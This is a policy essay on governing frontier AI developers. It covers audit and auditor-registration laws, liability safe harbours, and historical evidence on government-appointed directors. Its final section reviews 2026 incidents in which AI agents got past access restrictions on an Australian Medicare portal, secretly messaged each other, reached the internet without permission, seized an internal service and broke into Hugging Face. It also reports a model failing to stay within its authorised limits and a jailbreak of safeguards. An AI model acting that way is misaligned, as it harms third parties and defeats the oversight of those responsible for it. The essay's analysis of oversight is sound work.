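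The protection in Ball's scheme would not have stopped Hugging Face from suing OpenAI over the July break-in, because no customer had misused a model. The scheme also leaves consumer protection and civil rights laws in force, so an attorney general could still use them.

Ball wants several certifiers to compete on both cost and methods. Competition among certifiers, unlike competition among advocates, could make corruption easier if a developer can choose the most lenient one. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. Somebody would still have to watch the government, since it would oversee the certifiers.

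### What the new audit laws require

California has adopted the outside audits in this idea without the legal protection offered in exchange, through a bill called SB 813. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names the bill's sponsor as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. An earlier version might have protected developers of certified systems in court, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, but the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such protection. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under the new standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

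The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what qualifies an auditor as an "independent verification organization". Developers do not have to hire one. Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its governance and any changes in its funding that bear on its independence, but the report does not have to include what it found at any company.

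AB 1405, which became law on the same day, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and that from then on auditors must register before selling AI audits covered by the law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Without that ban, a company can more easily reward a lenient auditor with a job later.

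Illinois is the first of the three states with frontier AI laws to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the engrossed bill, an earlier text than the final law, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may forbid copying and limit note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

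The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer is following the rules, including its own published safety plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass by following it. The audit could still help an attorney general, who would otherwise have to discover a breach without inside information. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes Illinois's enforcement rules as nearly identical to those of California and New York, which rely on the attorney general. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement may make the Illinois law more vulnerable than the other two to a challenge from the federal government.

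At the federal level there are only promises. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

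| Arrangement | Must developers have an outside check? | What outsiders learn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | No | The auditor's methods | In force from January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | No, but auditors must register | Who the registered auditors are | Registry due by January 2029 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, every year, if they are large | A summary and a redacted report | Audits from January 2028 |
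| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | No enforceable right to anything | Signed September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | No, two companies have pledged it | No enforceable right to anything | Pledged September 2026 |

Under both SB 813 and the Illinois bill, a developer can pay its auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. This removes the crudest conflict of interest. But an auditor that earns $5 million a year from a developer knows it could lose next year's contract if it writes a harsh report. The people at risk are not its clients, and it has no duty to argue for them. If the state chose the auditor and billed the developer, the developer would have much less influence over the result.

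Evaluators embedded in a company while it trains and tests its models could see problems that a yearly audit misses. How useful they are to outsiders depends on whether they can publish what they see and whether the company can dismiss them. An advocate with a legal right to their findings could take a dispute to court, but an evaluator working at the company's invitation probably could not.

### The case for limited government

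The policy analyst Adam Thierer thinks political control of new technology is often the greater danger. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He thinks society can usually correct other problems as they appear, through courts, competition and existing law. Rules that require permission first prevent inventions, and the people who would have benefited do not know what they have lost.

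Those people can also lack representation. Suppose a new model would help to develop a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 10 million people. An advocate wins a three-month delay that halves the risk. With these invented figures, the delay costs

10,000 × 1/4 = 2,500 lives,

and saves

10 million × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 5,000 lives.

If the original risk was ten times smaller, the delay saves only 500 lives and does far more harm than good. An advocate whose job is to argue for safety would have reason to ask for the delay in both cases. This is a serious objection to giving the advocate a veto, but a weaker one if the advocate can only argue.

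Thierer's second worry is abuse. Officials who can approve or block a technology attract lobbying from established companies, and can use that power to reward allies or control information. The danger is greatest where the government owns shares or holds a golden share, because an official could threaten a vote or a veto for reasons unrelated to safety. A public advocate has much less power to abuse, although it could use confidential documents to harass a developer.

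Correcting problems as they appear works best when the first accident is small. A catastrophe could be impossible to correct, and Thierer's rule already makes an exception if somebody can make a compelling case that there will be serious harm. For frontier AI, most of the evidence is inside the companies, so somebody outside them would need access to it to make that case. This is one of the jobs a public representative could do.

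Weil shares some of this distrust of regulators. He expects them to understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and to make some rules too strict and others too lax. But he would have developers pay heavy damages for catastrophes that have not happened, which someone who wants to leave inventors alone would probably see as another form of control. A court could not follow both Weil and Ball after the attack on the hospital, because Weil would charge the developer for the hospital's losses and for the larger risk, while Ball would protect the developer if it had a certificate.

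### OpenAI's federal blueprint

A regulator could examine models without a separate public representative. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) argues that democratic governments, not companies, should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI. It proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release.

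CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not stop the release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Large developers would also need a yearly outside audit, and organisations certified by CAISI would regularly assess matters such as model security and the company's internal use of its models. This is considerably more than Illinois requires. The blueprint also rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, which would rule out at least the broader forms of protection that certified developers might want.

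OpenAI has a direct interest in the outcome. Under the blueprint, the federal framework would override state laws that regulate the same frontier safety risks. That would probably displace SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and end the power of state attorneys general to enforce them. OpenAI argues that one national standard would give companies certainty and that the most important risks are national or international. Both points are reasonable, and a company with customers in every state would benefit from a single standard even if it were perfectly safe.

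The blueprint gives no advocate a right to be heard. Because CAISI would only make recommendations, an advocate who thought a model too dangerous would have no decision to appeal. Publishing the findings would help journalists, investors and attorneys general, but they might learn of a serious danger only after the model was available. If CAISI could not finish its tests by its deadline, even because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

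## Whether government-appointed directors protect outsiders better than other directors

Supporters of stakeholder governance want to change directors' duties, as Delaware does for public benefit corporations, while supporters of government ownership want to change who appoints directors. A law could make either change without the other. Anthropic's directors must weigh the public's interests, but founders and trustees choose them. A government appointee at an ordinary company would still owe the usual duty to shareholders.

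American company law in principle treats all directors alike. The law firm Honigman cites the American Bar Association's 1994 guidebook, under which directors should use independent judgment for the benefit of all shareholders, even if a union, a creditor or a controlling shareholder put them on the board. But Honigman adds that, in practice, people usually expect such directors to represent their sponsors.

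If directors' behavior depends mainly on their written duties, directors whom the law allows to protect workers should do so, even though shareholders elect them. If it depends more on who appoints them, directors chosen by workers or governments should behave differently from their colleagues. The table shows four kinds of director for which there is some evidence.

| Director | Who decides whether the director stays | Whom the director should serve |
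|---|---|---|
| Ordinary directors in US states with "constituency statutes" | Shareholders | The company, with permission to consider workers and others |
| Worker directors in Germany | The workforce | The company as a whole |
| Presidential appointees at Comsat and Fannie Mae | The US president | Unsettled |
| Security directors at foreign-owned US defence contractors | The owner, but only with the Pentagon's consent | National security as well as the company |

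### Directors with permission to protect workers

During the wave of hostile takeovers that began in the 1980s, more than 30 US states passed constituency statutes. These laws let directors consider workers, customers, suppliers and local communities when somebody offers to buy the company. Unions supported the laws, hoping directors would resist buyers who planned layoffs.

*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) tested whether directors used this freedom. It examined 110 sales of sizeable listed companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, in 17 states with such statutes. Private equity firms have strong incentives to increase returns and often cut jobs, so a director who cared about workers had good reason to bargain for them.

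The directors bargained mostly for shareholders and executives. Shareholders got substantially more than the earlier market price. Executives frequently got extra payments, and many got promises that they would keep their jobs. Workers got almost nothing. According to Agenda (2020), which covered an early draft, in 95 percent of cases company leaders negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire employees. In a sample of 110, that would leave five or six deals with any limit, and the agreements denied workers the power to enforce it. A few buyers promised to keep the headquarters in place or to continue local philanthropy, but the promises were vague and the beneficiaries could not enforce them either.

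Bebchuk and colleagues blamed incentives. Directors and executives usually own shares and gain from a high price, but have no financial stake in how workers fare after the sale. A buyer who had to accept limits on layoffs might also pay less. Bebchuk and colleagues rejected more innocent explanations: that directors were unsure what the statutes allowed, worried that shareholders would vote the deal down, expected judges to follow the Delaware rule that directors who sell a company must seek the best price, or had absorbed a professional culture that puts shareholders first.

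Some workers and suppliers already had contracts that protected them, so the absence of new promises did not leave everyone exposed. The study acknowledges this but notes that legislators passed the statutes because they thought those contracts were inadequate. The study also lacks a comparison group of sales in states without a statute, but this matters less than it seems because there were hardly any protections that a statute could have produced.

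Directors who refused to sell are harder to account for, because the sample includes only completed sales. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that a director worried about workers would have asked for protections before giving up a profitable deal. This is persuasive for layoffs, which a contract can limit, but would be less so for something like a careful attitude to safety. Such an attitude is hard to write into a contract, so refusing the buyer might be the only way to preserve it.

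The Oxford economist Colin Mayer criticised Bebchuk and Tallarita's earlier article, which made the theoretical case. He thinks companies should commit themselves to solving problems profitably without causing new ones, which goes well beyond giving directors more discretion. OpenAI's charter is closer to his idea than to a constituency statute, because its directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they deal with safety. The 110 sales are strong evidence that permission alone achieves very little, but weaker evidence about a strict duty, and weaker still about a company that is not for sale, whose directors will have to live with the consequences of their decisions.

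### Directors whom workers elect

German law has long given workers seats on the supervisory boards of many companies, which appoint and oversee the managers. Until 1994, workers elected a third of the board in stock corporations of almost every size. A reform that year exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep their worker directors.

The reform created a natural experiment because the change in the law split similar firms into two groups, much as drawing lots would have. A corporation founded in July 1994 should have been much like one founded that September, except that it had worker directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared the two groups. It also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules did not change that August. If wages had also shifted between older and newer limited liability companies,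 something other than worker directors would have been responsible. The wage data came from German social security records, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Worker directors had no effect on wages or wage gaps, even in firms that could set pay flexibly. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020) reports that firms with worker directors had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 percent larger than those of firms without them, and that profits did not appear to suffer. The published article says more cautiously that worker directors, if anything, increased investment. An earlier version by Jäger and colleagues also found that these firms outsourced less of their work.

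One explanation for the lack of any effect on pay is that a third of the seats is too few. On a board of nine, three worker directors lose every vote in which the other six vote together. German unions also negotiate many wages for whole industries, which leaves less for a director to win inside one firm. But the directors may also have wanted new machinery more than higher pay. It makes a plant harder to close, and workers who expect to stay for 20 years might prefer that to a small rise.

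The result is weak evidence that a public director would not drain an AI company's resources, but it also suggests that the director might have little influence. Investors often fear that outsiders on the board will drain a company, and the German worker representatives did not. But electing them did not lead to higher pay, the most obvious thing workers want. A single public director on a board of seven would have less than half the voting strength that German workers had. The German firms with fewer than 500 employees were also far smaller than a leading AI developer, and the voters were the firms' own employees.

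### Presidential appointees at Comsat and Fannie Mae

In 1962 Congress authorised Comsat, a private company, to run the American side of international satellite communications. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six of its 15 directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three, even though the government owned no shares.

Jerome Breslow, Comsat's secretary, described its board in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984). The telephone company AT&T was Comsat's biggest customer, a competitor and a large shareholder, and it had three directors of its own on the board. Breslow recalled that some people at Comsat thought the company's future depended on keeping AT&T happy. The board had to set up a committee to check that contracts with AT&T were fair. AT&T had a great deal to gain from particular decisions, and Comsat plainly took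 notice of the three directors.

The president's three directors are harder to assess because the board usually acted by consensus. Management tried to settle objections before a meeting or postponed the vote. Breslow remembered very few recorded dissents, one of them from John Johnson, a senior Comsat executive who opposed a partnership with IBM. The board's records could therefore look the same whether a public director had privately prevented something harmful or had done nothing.

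Presidents interpreted the job of Comsat director loosely. For example, the White House (1975) announced the nominations of George Meany, the head of America's main federation of unions, and Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors whom Comsat's shareholders might well have elected themselves. There is no well-known case of the presidential directors stopping Comsat from harming the public.

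Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders so that they can lend again, had more presidential directors and a clearer conflict between public and private interests. Its shareholders elected 13 directors and the president appointed five. Investors assumed the government would rescue the company if it failed, so it could borrow more cheaply than its private competitors. Homebuyers probably got most of the benefit through lower mortgage rates, but shareholders also did well. In 1994 Fannie Mae earned 24 percent on its equity, against about 15 percent for American commercial banks.

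The law never explained what the five should do when those interests conflicted. Around 1900, the US Supreme Court had found that the government's directors at the Union Pacific railway had the same powers as the other directors "and no more". In 1974 it described the federal directors of another railway, Conrail, as having the same job as the rest of the board, which was to run the company at a profit.

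Fannie Mae also gave its presidential directors a stock plan intended to align their interests with the shareholders', so even someone who had no ties to the company when appointed could gain a financial stake in it. When the Reagan administration considered making Fannie Mae fully independent of the government, the company set up a political action committee to fight the idea, even though five of its directors were government appointees.

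Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's main competitor, and Sallie Mae, which bought student loans, had similar trouble. The housing secretary sat on Freddie Mac's board for about a year while his department was also its regulator. The department issued no rules affecting Freddie Mac in that time because it thought doing so would be improper. Sallie Mae reserved seven of its 21 board seats for presidential appointees and another seven for colleges. It still passed so little of the benefit of its cheap borrowing on to students that the Clinton administration decided to lend to them directly.

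President George W. Bush let the five presidentially appointed seats on Fannie Mae's board lapse in 2004. Four years later, the company's mortgage losses forced the government to take it over in one of the largest financial rescues in history. Of these boards, Fannie Mae's came closest to facing a rare disaster, but it no longer had presidential appointees by then, so the case can't show whether they would have protected outsiders better than other directors.

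### Government influence at Renault, U.S. Steel and Intel

Governments have used their shares and vetoes more visibly than their directors, most often to save jobs. The French state has long owned part of the carmaker Renault and appointed people to its board. It has used its stake to prevent plant closures, according to Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion piece that opposes government ownership. In 2015 the state temporarily raised its holding from about 15 to nearly 20 percent to defeat a proposal to deny long-term shareholders double votes. The law that created those double votes is named after Florange, a French town whose blast furnaces had shut down.

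The protection did not extend to workers abroad. In 1997 Renault announced that it would close its factory at Vilvoorde in Belgium, which employed about 3,100 people, even though the French state was still its largest shareholder. The Belgian workers had no votes in France. Someone abroad who is at risk from an American AI model would be in much the same position.

The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel dates from June 2025, when President Trump allowed Nippon Steel of Japan to buy the company. It gives the president a veto over plant closures and the right to name one director. About three months later, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that operations would stop in November, although it would continue to pay them. Fortune (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called the chief executive, said he would not allow the shutdown,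 and warned that Trump would use the golden share. The company dropped the plan within days.

*White House confirms use of 'golden share' to intervene at Granite City* (Bernard, 2025) quotes a statement in which the White House confirmed that it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The White House apparently never had to use the veto. A credible veto can therefore work faster than a seat on the board, provided that somebody tells the government in time. In this case, U.S. Steel had informed 800 people, so the news was bound to get out. An AI developer that planned to use a dangerous model only inside the company would have no reason to tell anybody.

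The main beneficiaries were the workers, their union and the town, but they gained less than the headlines suggested because the company had promised to keep paying the workers and the plant had already lost much of its work. Value the Markets' *US Steel changes course and will keep processing raw steel* notes that U.S. Steel had idled one of Granite City's blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023. The 2025 dispute was about whether the plant would continue to process steel slabs from elsewhere. The company said it would supply the slabs "indefinitely", according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). The first known use of the veto was to keep a local plant open, although officials had justified it as a matter of national security and the Associated Press describes the agreement behind it in those terms.

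Intel is nearly the opposite case, because the government has a large stake but few formal powers. The August 2025 deal gave the government 10 percent of Intel but no special right to information, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, which discourages a sale and helps keep manufacturing in American hands. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The chief executive went to the White House and kept his job. The government owned no shares at the time, so any influence Trump had over Intel did not come from shareholder votes.

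A government shareholder had appointees on Volkswagen's board while the company harmed the public. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes and appoints two of the supervisory board's 20 members, and workers' representatives fill ten other seats. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. About 11 million cars had the software. Young Conaway (2017), a Delaware law firm hostile to government directors, relays the argument that the state's investment and board seats contributed to a bad culture and misaligned incentives.

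That is difficult to prove, since carmakers without a government shareholder have also cheated. A simpler criticism is that two public directors and ten worker directors did not protect people who breathed the exhaust. They may not have known about the software, and directors cannot vote on something managers hide. But a special German law requires a two-thirds vote of Volkswagen's supervisory board to build or move a factory, while the engine software required no such vote.

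### Directors whom the Pentagon protects from dismissal

The best evidence on whether directors protect a diffuse public interest comes from American defence contractors. When a company with a foreign owner works on secret projects, the Pentagon often insists on directors who will keep the owner away from the secrets. In *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, Verstein (2018) used interviews, archives and freedom of information requests to study how this works. He counted almost 400 such companies, including the American businesses of Rolls-Royce, BAE and Siemens.

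The owner nominates these directors, and a Pentagon agency must approve them. They must be US citizens with security clearance and no earlier ties to the company. Owners tend to propose retired admirals and former intelligence officials because they expect the agency to accept them. Once in office, the directors are almost impossible to dismiss. The agency must agree to the removal and approve a replacement, and it suspects that any owner who asks is trying to bully a loyal director. A former senior official could not recall any removals in five years.

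The Pentagon's directors can see classified information that the owner's directors cannot, even when the owner's directors need it to understand the company's risks. The Pentagon's directors hold a board majority at nearly nine in ten of these companies. At 76 of them, or about 19 percent, the owner gives up almost all of its votes to a small group that elects the board and chooses its own successors.

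This arrangement separates appointment from removal, unlike most of the other cases. A foreign owner picks the director but cannot easily punish one who puts security first. If appointment alone determined a director's loyalty, these directors would favour the owner. The Pentagon evidently thinks that secure tenure, full information and a narrow mandate can outweigh the influence the owner gains by choosing the director. Nearly all the directors the president appointed at Comsat and Fannie Mae lacked all three.

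Verstein is less sure that it works. He calls the security results mixed, since some companies earn excellent inspection reports and others fail. A director whom nobody can dismiss may also become lazy, and the program gives officials and contractors chances to do each other favours. He thinks its cost often makes it a poor choice. He is tentative about all of this because the government refuses to say which companies are involved. Even so, he suggests similar directors might help control banks whose failure would endanger the whole economy, a risk that falls largely on outsiders.

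An AI developer might resist having these directors. Defence contractors accept them because they want the contracts, and the government can refuse to share its secrets with a company that does not. A developer that sells mainly to private customers would need another reason to agree, such as a law that made having these directors a condition of training the largest models. The directors' mandate would also be harder to write, because "do not release a model that is too dangerous" is a much less clear instruction than "keep this file from the owner".

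### Evidence that would settle the question

None of these cases shows how a public director would handle a rare catastrophic risk. Local jobs are easy to defend by comparison. The 800 workers at Granite City had names, a union and a date on which they would stop work, and Lutnick could point to them afterwards as proof that he had succeeded. Suppose instead that a safeguard cut the chance of an AI accident killing 80 million people by 1 in 100,000. On average it would save

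80 million × 1/100,000 = 800 lives.

Nobody could ever identify those 800 people. In almost every possible future, the accident would not have happened even without the safeguard, and the director who insisted on it would seem to have wasted money. A government that cares about workers in Illinois can still easily neglect this kind of risk.

The published cases are also unrepresentative, because journalists report it when a minister saves a factory but seldom hear about it when a director talks colleagues out of a bad idea. This probably makes vetoes look more effective than directors. The evidence suggests that directors need protection from being fired by the people whose plans they may have to oppose, and that a vague duty to the public adds little if the director also owns stock in the company. It does not establish that governments would choose directors who care about distant or unlikely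 harm.

The most useful evidence from AI companies would come from a series of decisions about models that safety staff had warned about but most investors and employees wanted to release. Researchers would need to know what each director had read, how each one voted, who had appointed them, and whether they kept their seats. Outsiders learned much less than they might have from OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, because the board never explained in detail why it fired Sam Altman.

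To separate the effect of directors' duties from the effect of who appoints them, researchers would need some developers whose directors are chosen in the usual way but have a strict duty, and others whose directors are appointed by the government but have ordinary duties. Directors' duties already differ among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but so do the companies' size, ownership and culture, so a simple comparison would prove little. A law could create a fairer test by introducing government-appointed directors at different companies in different years, in random order. Researchers could then compare each company before and after the change.

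The small number of decisions would still be a problem. If five developers made a total of 20 major release decisions a year, and half of these came before boards with a public director, there would be 50 decisions of each kind after five years. Even if boards with a public director had delayed ten models and ordinary boards had delayed five, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A director who delayed every model would also score well on a count of delays. A better measure would be whether the board delayed the right models. Independent experts could read the old test results, without knowing how the board had voted, and judge which models should have waited. They could also check whether the papers the directors saw had shown any of the faults that appeared after release.

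Developers keep these papers secret, and some would remain dangerous to publish for years. A legislature could require companies to preserve them and show them to cleared researchers after, say, three years. Minutes alone would not be enough, because a board that works as Comsat's did will record a unanimous vote whatever its members thought beforehand. Each director would have to write down their view on the release before the meeting.

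## What each arrangement could see and stop in the events of 2026

Directors, attorneys general, advocates and auditors can act only on what somebody tells them. Four events of 2026 are documented well enough to compare what each would have known, whom they could have protected and how quickly. The US government made Anthropic withdraw a model, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and then into Hugging Face, and OpenAI decided not to release one of its models.

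### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), it was a version of the more restricted Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled the models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

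The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a new product to defend, and the government may have known more than it said.

The order also followed a dispute between Anthropic and the government. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply chain blacklist. This history is a reason to want to see the government's evidence, but it does not show that the danger was invented.

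Paying customers had whatever rights Anthropic's contract gave them. Anthropic could have gone to court, although the main US export control statute exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review. Foreign users could not vote in the United States and probably had no legal claim. If the danger was real, the order protected people whose systems hackers might have attacked, but none of those people could have persuaded a court to order the model withdrawn.

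### Eighty-eight days at the Medicare portal

On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. There it got past the restrictions and opened both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. In Australian dates, the delay had three parts:

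- 19 June to 12 August, 54 days: nobody is known to have noticed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by the end of this period, after a review of billions of agent runs.
- 12 August to 10 September, 29 days: OpenAI knew but did not tell the government.
- 10 to 15 September, 5 days: Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had OpenAI's email but had not yet taken the portal offline.

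OpenAI sent the email at 2.42am to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month.

The damage was small. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI told Information Age the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia might be able to claim the cost of its investigation. Ordinary Australians had lost nothing that a court would normally compensate, though they had good reason to want to know that the portal was vulnerable.

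Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach in a review it had begun after the Hugging Face break-in. So the Australian government learned of the June intrusion largely because of the Hugging Face break-in in July.

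### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In May, agents that it meant to keep apart during training began leaving each other messages on a message board, and some agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw examples late that month. But the leaders responsible for security incidents in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

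OpenAI's technical report gives the later dates. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that it could continue. On 5 July a second alarm led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

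Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and notified law enforcement. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported the loss of some internal data and credentials, but it could not name the attacker. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Another alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July it connected them to the attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. California's complaint gives a different account, alleging that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. A court may have to decide which account is right, because the answer would help show how well OpenAI was watching its own tests.

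Hugging Face had a good private claim once OpenAI had identified itself. A claim for carelessness does not require malice, so Hugging Face could bring one even though its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had also used an account and a piece of software belonging to customers of two other companies. Those customers had weaker claims because their losses were probably small, and people whom a similar attack might hit next had no claim at all.

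OpenAI stopped the tests, and by 29 July it had shut down every known model in the family responsible. The attack had slowed on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. METR's investigators did not know why so many ended then, so chance may have limited the damage.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI seems to have made this decision itself.

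Nobody outside the company could have won this result in court. No one had been injured yet, and a claim of future injury would have rested on a chain of guesses at least as long as the one that defeated the claimants in *Clapper*. Customers who wanted the model had no right to it. The public heard about the danger from the press, after OpenAI had dealt with the release.

### What directors could have done

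OpenAI already has a body much like the one that supporters of stakeholder governance want. Its safety committee can halt a release, which is the right power for GPT-6.1 Astra. That power was of little use against the Hugging Face break-in, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The directors could still have pressed the chief executive to stop the tests, but only if they had known what was wrong. The company's incident leaders did not understand the agents' messages in early July, so a part-time director very probably did not either.

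A board could have been more useful in the Medicare portal incident. The security team had a written record by 12 August, and a director who read it could have insisted that the company call the Australian government. Waiting for more facts is an ordinary management mistake, and an outside director might well have corrected it. But OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and no board can handle each one separately. It would have needed a general rule, such as a deadline for notifying every victim.

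A director appointed by the US government would have read the same papers and had one vote. The director might have warned officials sooner, if the law allowed directors to share the company's secrets. It is less clear that the warning would have reached Australia, because the director might have seen the Medicare incident as a diplomatic embarrassment and preferred to keep it quiet.

A government director at Anthropic would have been in an awkward position after the Fable 5 order, with duties to a company whose product the government had just withdrawn. The government did not need a director to withdraw it. A golden share with a veto over releases could have covered Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra, but not the two intrusions, because they happened during OpenAI's internal work.

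### What outsiders could have done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI 118 days after it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. That was fairly quick for a major lawsuit, but the suit could affect only OpenAI's later tests. He could do little about Fable 5, because a state generally cannot represent its citizens against the federal government, and OpenAI had no duty under its agreement with him to report a model it decided not to release.

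A public advocate with the access rights proposed earlier would have had more information. If the law had required OpenAI to notify the advocate of serious incidents in testing, a notice on 5 July would have left the advocate six days before the break-in to understand something that OpenAI's leaders had missed and persuade a regulator or a judge to stop the tests. Success would have been possible but unlikely. The advocate would have had a better chance with a question that allowed more time, such as why OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its own system.

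The Medicare portal is an easier case for the advocate. If notified in mid-August, the advocate would have had a month to ask why nobody had told the Australians, and asking might have been enough to get them told.

The Fable 5 case is harder, because an advocate charged with protecting outsiders' safety might have supported the suspension. Only Anthropic would then have argued for the users who lost the model. The advocate could at least have asked to see the government's evidence. Anthropic, which accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, similarly wanted a fair and transparent process for doing so, set out in statute.

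Outside testers examined Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic says these testers, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. The testing did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic had said at launch that testers would probably find ways around the safeguards eventually, so the disagreement was about how much a narrow weakness mattered. An auditor can measure a weakness, but someone else has to decide whether it justifies withdrawing a model.

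An auditor could have found one cause of the Hugging Face break-in before it happened. OpenAI's software monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. Anyone with a list of what the software monitored could have spotted the gap. But an auditor working under the Illinois bill might not have reported it if OpenAI's safety plan did not promise to monitor these tests.

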